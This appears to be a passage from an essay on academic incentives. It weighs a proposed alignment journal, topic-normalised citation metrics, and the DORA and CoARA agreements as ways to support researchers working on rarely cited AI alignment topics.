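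Some researchers now write only forum posts, which cite other forum posts. If they turned these posts into papers, Google Scholar could count references that it misses. Their citation totals would rise even though their work had no more readers.

A journal can also reward people without bringing them citations. Social Science Space describes a survey of British business and management academics in which 56% put journal status first. Some of them would give up substantial scholarly impact to publish in a top-rated journal. The others had little interest in the top rating, perhaps because they thought those journals were unlikely to publish their kind of research. This suggests that a prestigious alignment journal could keep some people working on a rarely cited topic, although the academics were considering journals that already had high status.

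### What happens if the journal becomes prestigious

The organisers acknowledge that the journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck". Economics shows how this might happen. James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan studied how economists are judged by their publications in five leading journals. Tenure and prize committees often rely on the number of these publications, according to the University of Chicago's *Study*, a news article about their work. Heckman said this encourages young economists to plan their research around the favourite topics of long-serving editors.

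In *The Tyranny of the Top Five Journals*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Heckman and Moktan argue that the system also favours follow-up work, which is easier to judge and more likely to give clean results. They urge economists to stop treating publication in these journals as a measure of achievement. Their argument about incentives is plausible, but evidence that committees reward certain journals doesn't show how many economists changed topic to publish in them.

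The Alignment Journal's editors say their choice of topics will depend on the board's expertise, which is reasonable because they need to understand the papers they accept. The board also approves and removes its own senior members. If universities came to rely on the journal, these eight people could greatly influence which theoretical agendas survived. The organisers plan to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, but these wouldn't show whether researchers were choosing topics to please the editors.

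Other journals might reduce this influence. In October 2026 the editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) replaced their annual deadline with year-round submissions. They said the old system had often assigned reviewers by availability instead of expertise, a fault the Alignment Journal's organisers want to avoid. Authors will still present their papers at the annual conference. Better-matched reviewers could make mainstream venues fairer to unusual safety papers, although experts in reinforcement learning may still see little value in alignment theory.

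### Comparing citations within topics

Evaluators could keep using citations but compare each paper only with others on its topic, although the averages for small topics would be unstable. There appears to be no study of whether researchers choose different topics when evaluators normalise citations this narrowly. Italy set the citation thresholds for its national qualification separately for each field, but Italian researchers still seem to have responded by citing themselves and their colleagues more, as Baccini and colleagues found. Comparing people within fields may make the competition fairer, but it doesn't stop them from inflating their counts.

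Narrow citation comparisons also can't help a new paper that nobody has cited yet, but a reviewer's summary can, because it is available as soon as the paper comes out. The two remedies could therefore work together, with summaries helping junior researchers and narrow comparisons helping senior ones.

### Agreements to limit metrics

Two international agreements recommend that evaluators rely less on numbers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, recommends against using journal-based measures such as the impact factor to judge individual papers or researchers. It doesn't rule out citation counts for individual papers, so a department could follow DORA and still prefer the candidate with the most citations.

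Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which grew out of a 2022 agreement, commit to basing assessment mainly on expert judgement and to abandoning inappropriate uses of metrics, including the h-index. These commitments apply more directly to citation-based evaluation, but members have to decide which uses are inappropriate.

No published study seems to show that joining either agreement changed whom an organisation hired or what its researchers worked on. Lim and colleagues' study of promotion policies didn't compare signatories with other organisations. A useful study would follow departments that joined at different times and see whether they began hiring from slower-growing topics. It would also need to check what committees did, not just their written rules.

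The Italian economics commissions favoured candidates in popular fields even without counting citations. Limiting metrics will do little for unpopular topics if the experts who replace them have similar preferences.

DORA could also weaken the Alignment Journal's main attraction for academics. A committee that followed DORA strictly would give a candidate no credit just for publishing in a prestigious journal, and would have to judge the paper itself. The reviewer's summary would still help that committee, especially if none of its members worked on alignment.
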